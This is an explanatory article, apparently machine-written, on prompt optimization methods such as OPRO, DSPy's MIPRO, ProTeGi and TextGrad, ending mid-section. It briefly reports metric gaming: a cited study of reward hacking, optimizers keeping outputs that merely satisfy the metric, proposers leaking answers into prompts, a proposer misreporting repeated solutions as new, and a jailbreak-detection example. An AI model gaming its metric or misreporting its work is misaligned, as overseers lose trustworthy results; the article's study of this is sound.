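# Prompt optimization by language-model feedback: training without weight updates

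## The basic loop: rollouts, scores and a revised prompt

Prompt optimization by language-model feedback is a family of methods that adapt a language model to a task by rewriting the text that accompanies each request, without changing the model. A program runs the model on sample tasks, scores the results and passes them to another model call, which writes a new version of the text. The program keeps the new version if it scores better, then repeats the cycle. Researchers have applied these methods to question answering, mathematics, code generation and simulated customer service.

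### Weights and prompts

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developers set during training, and on its prompt, the text it is given before it starts writing. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) treats these as two places where a model's knowledge can be stored. Knowledge in the weights is opaque to people, while knowledge in the prompt is in ordinary language, such as background information or a list of rules.

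Most prompts consist of instructions and examples, which *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats as separate components. The instructions describe the task, and the examples (also called demonstrations) pair sample inputs with good outputs. DSPy is a widely used software framework for programs built out of model calls, and its guide *Optimizers* adds the model's weights as a third thing that an optimizer can adjust. An optimizer that changes only instructions and examples needs no access to the weights, so it also works on closed models available only through a paid interface.

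Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly affect a model's accuracy. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM 2-L on a set of math word problems with several instructions devised by other researchers. The model answered 71.8% correctly with "Let's think step by step", 58.8% with a longer sentence that meant much the same, and 34.0% with no instruction. Developers have mostly found good wordings by trial and error, which *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) compares to tuning a classifier's weights by hand.

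### The parts of the loop

The *executor* is the model that performs the task under the current prompt. The *proposer* is the model, or model call, that reads past results and writes a revised prompt. Yang and colleagues call them the "scorer" and the "optimizer", and other papers call the proposer an optimizer LLM or a reflection LM. Neither model's weights change. One model can play both roles, but the proposer runs far less often than the executor, so developers can afford a stronger one. Biddulph and Carroll used the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B as executor and three of the most advanced models then available (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) as proposers.

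To start the loop, a developer supplies a program that calls the executor, a way to score its output and some sample tasks. DSPy's developers accept as few as five or ten tasks. The developer also writes the first prompt, called the *seed prompt*. Each later prompt that the loop proposes is a *candidate*, which the loop may keep. If the program makes several model calls with different jobs, a candidate is a set of prompts, one for each call.

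An *episode* is one attempt at one task, from the executor's start to its final output. It can be a single answer or a long run of searches, calculations and intermediate notes. The executor keeps no memory between episodes, so lessons from earlier ones can reach it only through the prompt. A *rollout* is the recorded run of one episode together with its score. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) counts budgets in rollouts because each one uses model calls, money and time.

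The *metric* is the function that turns an output into a score. Agrawal and colleagues write it as a function that takes an output *y* and some reference material *m*, such as a correct answer, a rubric or a set of software tests, and returns a number between 0 and 1. Exact match with the correct answer is among the simplest metrics. Khattab and colleagues also allow a metric to be a program that balances several concerns. Where no mechanical check exists, a language model, called the *judge*, can grade the output. The metric normally scores only the end of an episode, so if a system makes four model calls and its answer is wrong, the score alone doesn't show which call went wrong.

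Developers divide their tasks into three sets. The proposer may see everything about the *training* tasks, including the correct answers. Developers use the *validation* set to choose among candidates and save the *test* set until the loop has finished. They keep the sets separate because a proposer that has seen a task can write the answer, or a hint at it, into the prompt. When they choose the best of many candidates, its validation score also tends to be too high because it is partly luck. Agrawal and colleagues let their optimizers see validation scores but not the content of the validation tasks. Some methods are less strict. Yang and colleagues, for example, maximized accuracy on the training set itself.

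DSPy's developers suggest giving prompt optimizers 20% of the data for training and 80% for validation, often the reverse of the split used for neural networks. This is probably because a proposer can extract a usable rule from a few transcripts, but it takes many scores to tell which of two similar prompts is better.

### The objective and the update

With these parts in place, the aim of the loop fits on one line. Adapted from Agrawal and colleagues, it reads:

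$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[\mu\big(\Phi(x;\,p,\theta),\,m\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \#\text{rollouts}\le B$$

Here *x* is a task and *m* its reference material, drawn together from a distribution of tasks 𝒯. Φ is the system that attempts the task, with prompt *p* and fixed weights θ, μ is the metric, and 𝔼 is the average over the distribution. The goal is to find the prompt that gives the unchanged model the highest average score on tasks from 𝒯, using at most *B* rollouts. The original formula maximizes over prompts and weights together, so it also covers methods that adjust either. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) had already posed the prompt-only problem for a model they could reach only through an interface, in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*.

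Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the loop estimates it from the mean score on a limited sample, and these estimates quickly use up the available rollouts. In one run with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, Agrawal and colleagues used 6,871 rollouts. Their validation set held 300 tasks, so that many rollouts could score a candidate on the full set fewer than 23 times.

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why the best prompt can't be found directly. A prompt can be any string of text, so there are far too many possibilities to search exhaustively. The metric covers only the final result. The paper also assumes no access to gradients, which ordinary neural-network training uses to determine how a small change in each weight would affect the score. Developers also tend to have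 few tasks and little money for model calls. An optimizer therefore has to make an informed guess, test it and guess again.

Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, write one such step as

$$p_{t+1}=\Pi\big[\,p_t\oplus\rho(p_t,\phi_t)\,\big]$$

The current prompt is *p<sub>t</sub>*, and φ<sub>t</sub> is the feedback from running it, which consists of a batch of rollouts with their scores and usually an estimate from the validation set. The proposer's step, ρ, turns the prompt and the feedback into a suggested change. The sign ⊕ stands for applying the change, and Π stands for the decision to accept or reject the result.

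In a typical round, the program runs the executor on a small batch of training tasks and gives the proposer the current prompt, the transcripts and the scores. The proposer returns a revised prompt. The program runs the executor on the same tasks with the revised prompt and discards the revision if the average score has not improved. Otherwise, it scores the revision on the validation set and adds it to the candidates. When the budget runs out, the program returns the candidate with the highest validation score.

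The formula is a simplification because it follows a single prompt as it changes. Several methods keep many candidates at once, and some write each new prompt from a history of earlier prompts and scores, with no single parent. The general algorithm of Opsahl-Ong and colleagues covers these cases by giving the optimizer an internal state, which it updates with each new score and uses to propose the next prompt. Singh and colleagues themselves used a simpler procedure, without the repetition or the acceptance test, in which a coding agent analyzes a fixed collection of rollouts and writes the improved prompt in one pass.

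### An example: the second search query

Agrawal and colleagues ran their method on HotpotQA, a collection of 113,000 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Their system first searches with the question itself, and one model call summarizes the articles it finds. A second call uses the question and summary to write another search query. A third summarizes the new articles, and a fourth writes the answer. Each call has its own prompt, so a candidate is a set of four prompts. The researchers used 150 tasks for training, 300 for validation and 300 for the test, with GPT-4.1 Mini as the executor.

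The seed prompt for the second query was a single line that named the two inputs and the field to produce, with no advice on what makes a query good. During the loop, the proposer received transcripts, scores and, for each attempt, text feedback listing the relevant articles the system had not yet found.

By the end, the line had grown to about a page. The new prompt explains where the query fits in the two-stage search and that its purpose is to find "missing pieces". It warns against rephrasing the original question or asking again for facts already in the summary, and recommends looking for a broader or related subject that the summary mentions in passing. For example, if the first search found a song and the question is about the album, the query should look for the album. If the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the query should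 ask about the region. The prompt includes a sample query for the parish case, about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011, which is so specific that it presumably comes from a training task.

The system's test score rose from 38 to 69 out of 100 with the full set of prompts produced by the loop. The experiment did not measure how much of that gain came from the prompt for the second query. The loop had also expanded the prompts for the first summary and the final answer into long instructions, but it left the prompt for the second summary unchanged.

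### How reinforcement learning changes weights

Reinforcement learning can start from the same tasks and the same metric, but it stores the result in the weights. The usual point of comparison for prompt optimizers is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or *GRPO*, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for training models on mathematics. For each question the model writes a group of answers, which differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. A reward function scores them. The algorithm then computes for each answer *i* an advantage, its score relative to the rest of the group:

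$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model writes four answers, of which one is right and scores 1 while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights slightly, making the tokens of the right answer more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the update as a comparison of several answers to one question. If all four answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the scores for that question do not change the weights.

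In this basic form of GRPO, every token in an answer has the same advantage. A sound first step in a wrong solution therefore loses probability along with the mistake that followed it, and the algorithm needs many samples to distinguish useful steps from harmful ones. To keep changes gradual, GRPO limits how much a single update can improve the training objective by shifting a token's probability, and it penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. The older method PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) also trains a separate model, typically of similar size, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

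GRPO uses many attempts. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question from a pool of about 144,000 questions. When Agrawal and colleagues compared GRPO with their prompt optimizer, they ran GRPO for 500 steps with 12 attempts at each of 4 tasks per step, or 24,000 rollouts in total. GRPO also needs access to the weights, which rules out most closed models. It reduces the evaluation of each answer to one number, while a proposer can also read the error message or the list of missing articles behind the score.

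### The main methods by date

ProTeGi (Pryzant and colleagues) appeared in May 2023, OPRO (Yang and colleagues) in September 2023, and DSPy (Khattab and colleagues) in October 2023. TextGrad (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues) and MIPRO (Opsahl-Ong and colleagues) followed in June 2024, and GEPA (Agrawal and colleagues) in July 2025.

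## Search guided by scores: OPRO and the DSPy optimizers

In some loops, the proposer's feedback on earlier prompts is mainly their scores, with little or no written diagnosis of what went wrong. If one instruction scores 63 and another 78, the second evidently works better, but the scores don't show why. The loop therefore has to try many prompts and look for a pattern. In OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), a language model looks for the pattern in a list of past prompts and their scores. MIPRO, one of the DSPy optimizers, instead uses a statistical model that picks from a fixed set of prompts.

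### How OPRO works

OPRO sends the proposer a text that Yang and colleagues call the *meta-prompt*. It starts with the 20 best instructions so far, listed from worst to best with their scores. It then gives three random tasks from the training set, with their correct answers and a marker where the new instruction will go. It ends with a request for an instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible.

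At each step, the program sends the meta-prompt to the proposer eight times and usually gets several different instructions, because the proposer's output is sampled randomly. The executor then answers the same set of training tasks under each instruction, without random sampling, and the percentage of correct answers becomes that instruction's score. The program adds the new instructions to the list, keeps only the best 20 and starts the next step.

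An OPRO run lasts 200 steps by default. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, OPRO scored each instruction on 3.5% of the 7,473 training problems, or about 260. A full run could use more than 400,000 rollouts (200 steps × 8 instructions per step × 260 problems), though each rollout was only one short answer.

Yang and colleagues varied the parts of this design one at a time. Listing the instructions from worst to best worked better than the reverse or a random order, perhaps because a model's output depends more on text near the end of its prompt. Results got worse when they removed the scores or the sample tasks, but ten sample tasks were no better than three. The proposer often repeated one instruction for tens of steps when there was too little randomness, and tended not to use the list when there was too much.

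The OPRO paper also tested whether the repetition was needed. When the model was asked for 50 instructions at once, none beat the seed prompt, "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.8% on the test set. The normal loop found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3%, after about five steps and 40 instructions. *OPT-BENCH* (2025) gives similar evidence from newer models on machine-learning and combinatorial problems. Most did better when they could see their past attempts, although for Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 the benefit shrank between 10 and 20 steps.

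### Lines, routes and valleys

OPRO can be applied to any problem whose solutions can be scored. Yang and colleagues first tried it on two mathematical problems with known solutions. One was linear regression, in which the proposer had to find the slope *w* and intercept *b* of a line through 50 points. Its prompt contained earlier guesses and the size of their errors, but neither the points nor the formula. GPT-4 found the true values in four to six steps on average when they lay within the range of the starting guesses, but needed about 50 steps when they lay farthest from those guesses. It was good at extending a trend. If the error fell as the guesses moved from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), it would most likely try (8, 4) next.

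The other was the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of points. With 10 points, all three proposers found the best route in every test problem. With 50 points, none did. Routes from GPT-4 were 11% longer than the best, those from GPT-3.5 were 133% longer, and those from Google's text-bison were 220% longer. A simple rule that builds the route by inserting one point at a time came within 9.8% of the best.

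Some of the failures were arithmetical, as when proposers made up the value of a function. They also repeated old solutions while announcing new ones. Others came from following the scores too faithfully. Yang and colleagues asked for the minimum of this function:

$$f(x,y)=(20-x)^2+(y-x^2)^2$$

The function's minimum is 0, at (20, 400), and both coordinates of each starting guess were between 10 and 20. At (10, 10) the value is 8,200, and jumping to (0, 0) lowers it to 400. The proposers often made a jump like this and got stuck, because the path from there to the minimum follows a narrow, curved valley.

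Newer work finds the same weakness. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (Guo and Bereyhi, 2026) tests models on problems such as dividing transmission power among radio channels. The models often came close to the best solution, but they became less reliable as the number of variables grew. Feedback on broken constraints and solution quality let them handle larger problems, though they still made numerical errors. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) describes OPRO-style methods as relatively strong on problems expressed in language and weak on continuous numerical ones. Prompt writing is a language problem, so these methods probably handle it better than the numerical results suggest.

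### OPRO's results on language tasks

On GSM8K, OPRO's best instruction for PaLM 2-L was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2% on the test set, against 71.8% for "Let's think step by step". On Big-Bench Hard, a suite of 23 tasks ranging from logic to recommending films, OPRO's instructions beat "Let's think step by step" by more than five points on 19 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with text-bison. These results are from 2023, and leading models now solve grade-school word problems easily.

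Much of the GSM8K gain may also be specific to the executor, a version of PaLM 2-L that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Text-bison had been, and it scored 68.5% with the best optimized instruction, against 65.6% with the best human one. With GPT-4 as proposer, text-bison scored only 62.7%.

The scores are also hard to explain. With PaLM 2-L, "Break this down." scored 79.9%, almost as high as the instruction to take a deep breath. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored only 49.4%, although it combines two phrases that scored 71.8% and 60.5% on their own.

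Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024), in *Revisiting OPRO*, repeated the GSM8K experiment with smaller models, each serving as both proposer and executor.

| Model | "Let's think step by step" | OPRO's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.3% | 29.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 32.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 39.4% | 28.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 71.3% | 76.9% |

OPRO helped Gemini Pro and the smallest Llama model, but the other three models did worse with its prompts than with the standard phrase. The best prompt it found for Llama 2 70B was "The correlation is present", which has nothing to do with the task. On the regression problem, Llama 2 13B generated no numbers and instead output a claim that it had tried gradient descent without success. The results also depended on the wording of the meta-prompt. Four versions of its request gave Llama 2 13B final accuracies between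 10% and 31%, so developers still had to tune a prompt by hand.

Newer small models are more capable, so there is no fixed model size above which OPRO starts to work. *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025) still found OPRO unreliable with Gemma 2 9B. On a task with two permitted labels, the optimized prompt replaced them with "Positive" and "Negative", which the metric did not accept. With Qwen2.5 32B, OPRO clearly improved results on two sets of financial questions and slightly improved them on the labeling task.

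Two studies gave the proposer information about failures as well as scores, and neither found that it helped. Yang and colleagues replaced the random sample tasks with tasks that the executor had got wrong, and the results were similar. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also write reflections on past failures. The reflections lowered accuracy in all 15 comparisons, on four Big-Bench Hard tasks, by about two points at most. Showing the proposer the past prompts closest in meaning to the current one helped more. The proposers may have been too weak to diagnose failures well, so we can conclude little from these results about what stronger models can do with written feedback.

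### What a module does and how its prompt says it

OPRO optimizes one instruction for one model call, while DSPy is designed for programs with several calls. DSPy separates what each call should do from the text of its prompt. The developer declares the task in a *signature* such as "question -> answer" or "context, question -> search_query", which names the inputs and outputs. A *module* carries out a signature with a particular technique. The ChainOfThought module adds a field for reasoning before the answer, and developers can switch to it by changing one word of code.

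DSPy builds the prompt from the signature and treats the instructions and demonstrations as settings for an optimizer (formerly called a "teleprompter") to choose. A developer who changes the model or adds a step can rerun the optimizer on the new program instead of rewriting the prompts by hand.

The early optimizers worked mainly on demonstrations, which they collected by *bootstrapping*. The optimizer runs the program on training tasks and records the input and output of every module. If the final output passes the metric, the optimizer keeps each module's input and output as a possible demonstration for that module; otherwise, it discards the run. For example, a program might write two search queries and then answer a question. The developer supplies only the question and the correct answer. If the program answers correctly, the optimizer keeps both queries as possible examples, so no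 one has to label good queries by hand.

This method assumes that a correct answer comes from good intermediate steps. But a program can reach the right answer despite a useless query, and the optimizer would then keep that query as a demonstration. One safeguard is to collect many sets of demonstrations, score the program with each and keep the best set. If the program rarely succeeds, a stronger program can act as a teacher and supply the successful runs.

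Khattab and colleagues tested bootstrapping with GPT-3.5 on 300 GSM8K problems set aside for development. A ChainOfThought program scored 50.0% with no demonstrations and 63.0% with eight random question-and-answer pairs. It scored 80.3% with bootstrapped demonstrations, slightly above the 78.6% it scored with reasoning written by people.

They also bootstrapped a simpler program that had no field for reasoning, and two rounds raised its score from 24.0% to 64.7%. The selected demonstrations contained reasoning inside the answer field, which was possible because the metric checked only the final number. Nobody had asked for this reasoning, but the optimizer kept it because it raised the score.

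### A million combinations

When a program has several modules, the loop also has to determine which prompts are responsible for the program's overall score, a problem known as *credit assignment*.

Take a program with three modules, and suppose the proposer has written ten instructions and the optimizer has collected ten sets of demonstrations for each. That makes six choices with ten options apiece:

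$$(10\times10)^3=10^6\ \text{combinations}$$

Scoring all one million combinations on 300 validation tasks would take 300 million rollouts. Changing one choice at a time would take only 16,500, because there would be 55 combinations to score (the starting one and 54 variations), but it misses improvements that depend on each other. For example, a better search query may not raise the score until the answering module also makes better use of what the search finds.

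Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also extended OPRO to programs with several modules. Each module gets its own list of past instructions, each paired with the whole program's score. This is simple, but a good instruction gets a low score whenever another module's instruction is bad.

Their main answer was MIPRO (Multiprompt Instruction PRoposal Optimizer), which uses a *surrogate model*, a fast statistical model that estimates from past trials which combinations are likely to score well. Suppose it guides 300 trials in the example above, each on a random minibatch of 35 tasks. The trials cover only 0.03% of the combinations, but each one tests six options at once. If the search spread its trials evenly, each option would appear in about 30 of them, alongside many different partners, which is often enough to notice that one option tends to raise the score. The trials use 10,500 rollouts, and a check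 on all 300 tasks after every fifth trial adds another 18,000.

### How MIPRO searches

MIPRO first bootstraps several sets of demonstrations for every module. A model summarizes the training data by reading the tasks in batches and noting what they have in common until it finds nothing more to add. A model also reads the program's code and describes what the program is for and how it seems to work. The proposer then writes instructions based on both summaries, some of the bootstrapped demonstrations and a random tip, such as to be creative or to give the executor a persona. The tips make the instructions more varied.

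The search starts only when these options are ready. MIPRO's surrogate is a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, a standard tool for tuning the settings of machine-learning systems. It divides past trials into a high-scoring group and the rest, and favors combinations *c* for which this ratio is large:

$$\frac{\ell(c)}{g(c)}$$

Here ℓ(*c*) is the estimated probability of the combination in the high-scoring group, and *g*(*c*) is its probability among the other trials. If an instruction makes up 40% of the choices in the high-scoring group and 8% in the rest, its ratio is 5, and the search will try it more often. MIPRO uses a version that estimates the choices jointly, so it can find options that work well together.

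Minibatch scores are noisy, so MIPRO regularly takes the combination with the highest average so far and scores it on the full set of tasks. At the end, it returns the best of the fully evaluated combinations. DSPy's current version, MIPROv2, uses minibatches of 35 tasks and runs a full evaluation every five trials by default.

With this division of labor, the proposer doesn't have to work out which module caused a score. The drawback is that MIPRO writes all its instructions before the search begins, so it can use the scores to choose among them but not to write new ones. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also tested a variant, MIPRO++, that uses the scores to learn how to prompt the proposer, for example whether to include the data summary and which tip to give.

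### Seven programs

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues compared their optimizers on seven tasks, with Llama 3 8B as executor and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as proposer. The table shows average test scores over five runs for the original program and three of the optimizers. The first is MIPRO restricted to instructions, and the second bootstraps demonstrations and picks the best set by random search.

| Task | Original | Instructions only | Demonstrations only | MIPRO (both) |
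|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoNe (logic with negation) | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| HotpotQA with format rules | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Iris (classifying flowers) | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Iris with a misspelled seed prompt | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
| Heart disease | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

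MIPRO had the highest average on five of the seven tasks, though on HotpotQA its lead was not statistically significant. Most of the gain usually came from demonstrations. Even the simple random search beat the best instruction-only method on most tasks.

The exception was the version of HotpotQA with format rules, which the researchers designed to test instructions. Names of people had to be in lower case, dates had to end with "Peace!", and most other answers had to be in capitals. An instruction can state all of these rules at once, which is more than a few demonstrations can show. The seed prompt already stated them, so the optimizers, which were poor at working out rules, did not have to. On heart disease, where the seed prompt gave no criteria for a diagnosis, new instructions did not help at all.

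The largest gains call for some caution. The original heart disease program answered a yes-or-no question correctly only 26.8% of the time, well below chance. Many of its answers were probably in a form the metric did not accept, so part of the improvement may come from demonstrations that showed the expected format.

### MIPROv2 in 2026

MIPROv2 still does well against newer methods when it starts from a sensible prompt. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, compared it with GEPA, TextGrad and their own method, PrefPO, on nine Big-Bench Hard tasks. They ran each optimizer ten times per task, with GPT-4o as the executor and GPT-5 as the proposer. PrefPO averaged 87.5%, MIPROv2 87.3%, GEPA 87.0% and TextGrad 85.0%. The differences between the top methods were mostly within one standard deviation. GPT-4o scored 71.3% with a basic prompt and 82.9% with three worked examples that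 came with the dataset. Well-chosen examples alone therefore provided much of the improvement.

MIPROv2's prompts were also the most repetitive, with 34% repeated text compared with 1.4% for PrefPO. Much of the repetition probably comes from demonstrations that share a format. On one task, MIPROv2 kept up with the other methods when there were few training examples but stopped improving as the researchers added more.

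The ranking changes when the seed prompt is poor. *ESPO* (2026) started every optimizer from the same deliberately weak prompt on seven datasets. MIPROv2 averaged 44.0%, compared with 70.9% for GEPA and 74.7% for ESPO, the paper's own method. COPRO, an older DSPy optimizer that rewrites instructions according to their scores, reached 50.9%. In both GEPA and ESPO, the proposer revises the prompt based on failed attempts. MIPROv2 has no such step, and a weak prompt also leaves it with fewer successful runs to take demonstrations from.

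## Written criticism used as a gradient: ProTeGi and TextGrad

A failed attempt usually contains more information than its score. ProTeGi and TextGrad use that information by asking a model to describe what went wrong. Both papers compare this criticism to the gradient that guides ordinary neural-network training, and both methods replace steps of that training with model calls. Later experiments suggest that the criticism often helps but does not behave much like a gradient.

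### What a gradient does

Suppose a model has a single weight, *w*, and multiplies its input by *w* to get a prediction, *y*. If the input is 2 and the weight is 3, the prediction is 6. If the correct answer is 10, the prediction is 4 too low. Training requires a number, called the loss, that measures the size of the error. A common choice is the squared difference, which here is 16.

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. The chain rule finds it by multiplying the rates at each step between the two:

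$$\frac{dL}{dw}=\frac{dL}{dy}\times\frac{dy}{dw}=-8\times 2=-16$$

The negative sign means a higher weight would lower the loss, so training raises the weight. With a step size of 0.01, the weight goes from 3 to 3.16 and the loss falls from 16 to about 13.5.

Backpropagation applies the chain rule backward from the loss through a neural network's layers to compute a gradient for every weight. These gradients depend on the answer recorded as correct. If someone had mistakenly recorded the answer above as 2, the gradient would be +16, and training would move the weight in the wrong direction.

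### How ProTeGi edits a prompt

ProTeGi runs the current prompt on a batch of training tasks and collects the errors in groups of four. For each group, a model call gives four reasons the prompt might have caused those errors. Pryzant and colleagues call each reason a "gradient". Another call reads the prompt, the errors and one of the reasons, and rewrites the prompt to fix the problem. A numerical gradient points toward higher loss, so training moves the opposite way. Similarly, the reason describes a flaw and the rewrite should remove it. ProTeGi has no step size, so the model decides how much to change the prompt.

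A further call paraphrases each new prompt twice, which produces more candidates. The program keeps the four best prompts after each round and develops all of them, a procedure called beam search. To find the best four without scoring every candidate on every task, it repeatedly tests the prompt with the highest value of

$$Q(p)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(p)}}$$

Here *Q*(*p*) is the prompt's estimated score, *N*(*p*) is the number of tests it has had, *t* is the current round of testing and *c* is a constant. The second term is large for prompts with few tests, so the program doesn't discard a prompt after one unlucky result.

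Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi with GPT-3.5 on four yes-or-no tasks: detecting jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safeguards), hate speech, false statements and Arabic sarcasm. It improved on the seed prompts by 15.3% on average. It beat a method that only paraphrased prompts and kept the best by 3.9%, so most of the gain could be achieved without criticism. Scores on all four tasks peaked after about three rounds.

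The criticism sometimes misled the proposer. In one jailbreak example, a user asked for common child grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project, and the executor missed the attack. The criticism was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks. The proposer then rewrote the prompt to detect whether a message was related to child grooming, which is a different task. In a hate speech example, the proposer did not use the criticism and wrote its own definition of hate speech.

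### TextGrad's backward pass

In ProTeGi, a language model criticizes the prompt directly. *TextGrad* adds a counterpart to the chain rule, so that criticism can pass back through several steps. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues published a version of the TextGrad work in *Nature* as *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback* (2025).

| Numerical training | TextGrad |
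|---|---|
| Compute the loss | Evaluate the output, in words or with a test |
| Find how the loss changes with the output | Ask a model how to improve the output, given the evaluation |
| Use the chain rule to find how the loss changes with the weight | Ask a model how to improve the prompt, given the output and the criticism of it |
| Move the weight against the gradient | Ask a model to rewrite the prompt using the criticism |

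The third row is the important one. The numerical chain rule multiplies two rates, whereas TextGrad pastes the criticism of the output into its request for criticism of the prompt:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\,\text{prompt}}=\nabla_{\text{LLM}}\Big(\text{prompt},\ \text{output},\ \frac{\partial L}{\partial\,\text{output}}\Big)$$

The symbol ∇<sub>LLM</sub> stands for a model call, and each fraction stands for a piece of text.

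One of the paper's examples is a counting question in which someone has three yams and one each of six other vegetables, and wants to know the total. The executor listed the yams as one item and answered 7 instead of 9. A useful criticism would be that it counted three yams as one. The next call has to turn this criticism into advice about the prompt. In the paper, the advice was to make the executor state each quantity and the sum, and to check every intermediate step. The final call puts that advice into the prompt. After a full run on such questions, the prompt included instructions to list each item with its quantity, add up the list and double-check the total.

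The same procedure works for systems with many calls. While the system runs, TextGrad records which texts went into producing which others, and this record forms a graph. It then starts at the evaluation and works backward. For each text *v*, it collects criticism from every later text *w* that was produced directly from it:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}=\bigcup_{w\,\in\,\text{successors}(v)}\nabla_f\Big(v,\,w,\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\Big)$$

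Suppose a system writes a summary, uses it to write a search query, and then uses both the summary and the search results to write an answer. TextGrad criticizes the answer first, then the search results and the query. It produces two criticisms of the summary, one for its effect on the query and one for its effect on the answer. It includes both when requesting criticism of the prompt that produced the summary. Each link in the graph requires at most one extra model call.

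TextGrad also borrows batching and momentum from numerical training. It joins the criticisms from a batch of tasks into one long text, much as ordinary training adds up the gradients. Momentum normally carries part of earlier updates into the next one, and TextGrad imitates this by showing the proposer earlier versions of the prompt.

A model's criticism can also be unrelated to the loss. In another of the paper's examples, the executor correctly counted eight animals, but the criticism recommended a shorter answer to speed up the program that checked its correctness. TextGrad then requested changes to the prompt based on this criticism.

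### TextGrad's experiments

TextGrad's prompt experiments used GPT-3.5 as executor and GPT-4o as critic and proposer. Each run had 12 steps with three training tasks per step, and the program kept a new prompt only if that prompt did better on the validation set. The DSPy optimizer in the comparison chose up to eight demonstrations by random search.

| Task | Seed prompt | DSPy demonstrations | TextGrad |
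|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 77.8% | 84.9% | 91.9% |
| Word sorting | 76.7% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| GSM8K | 72.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

Adding DSPy's demonstrations to TextGrad's instructions raised the GSM8K score to 82.1%. In the later comparison by Singhal and colleagues, TextGrad scored two points lower than GEPA.

Most of TextGrad's other experiments improved individual answers instead of a prompt. On 39 hard programming problems, GPT-4o solved 23% on the first attempt, 31% with an earlier self-correction method and 36% with TextGrad. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, TextGrad raised its accuracy from 51% to 55%. TextGrad revised each answer three times and took a majority vote over all versions, so the vote may explain part of that gain. The researchers also used TextGrad to design molecules and adjust radiotherapy plans, and evaluated the results by computer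 simulation.

### The gradient hypothesis

TextGrad's developers call gradients a "metaphor" for written feedback, but they also use the analogy to justify borrowing techniques from numerical training. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned the analogy into a testable claim in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. The claim, which they call the *gradient hypothesis*, is that written feedback from a language model behaves like a gradient and that the chain rule applies to it.

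If the hypothesis is correct, passing criticism back step by step should work better than asking for a new prompt all at once. Wrong answers in the training data should make the prompt worse, and if the answers are consistently wrong, the prompt should lead the model to reproduce the errors. Many passes over a small training set should also cause overfitting, in which the training score keeps rising while the test score stalls or falls.

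Melcer and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three datasets: GPQA Diamond, logic puzzles about who is lying (Web of Lies), and arithmetic with invented operators (Multistep Arithmetic). Each standard run took ten steps through 30 training tasks. In *naive* runs, every new prompt replaced the old one, as in gradient descent. In *validated* runs, the program generated three candidates per step and kept the best only if it beat the current prompt on 50 validation tasks. Validation used so many tokens that they ran each validated configuration only 5 times, compared with 30 times for each naive one.

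They first compared the gradient-like chain of three calls with a single call that read the evaluated attempts and wrote a new prompt. The chain was significantly better in one of six comparisons, the naive runs on Web of Lies (*p* = 0.0037). The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. On Multistep Arithmetic, the single call may have been better in the naive runs, but the result narrowly missed the significance threshold of 0.025 (*p* = 0.030).

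### Training on wrong answers

Next, the researchers deliberately gave the proposer wrong answers. For GPQA they marked the next option as correct, for Web of Lies they made up a random answer, and for Multistep Arithmetic they added a random whole number between −10 and 10. Each question kept the same altered answer throughout.

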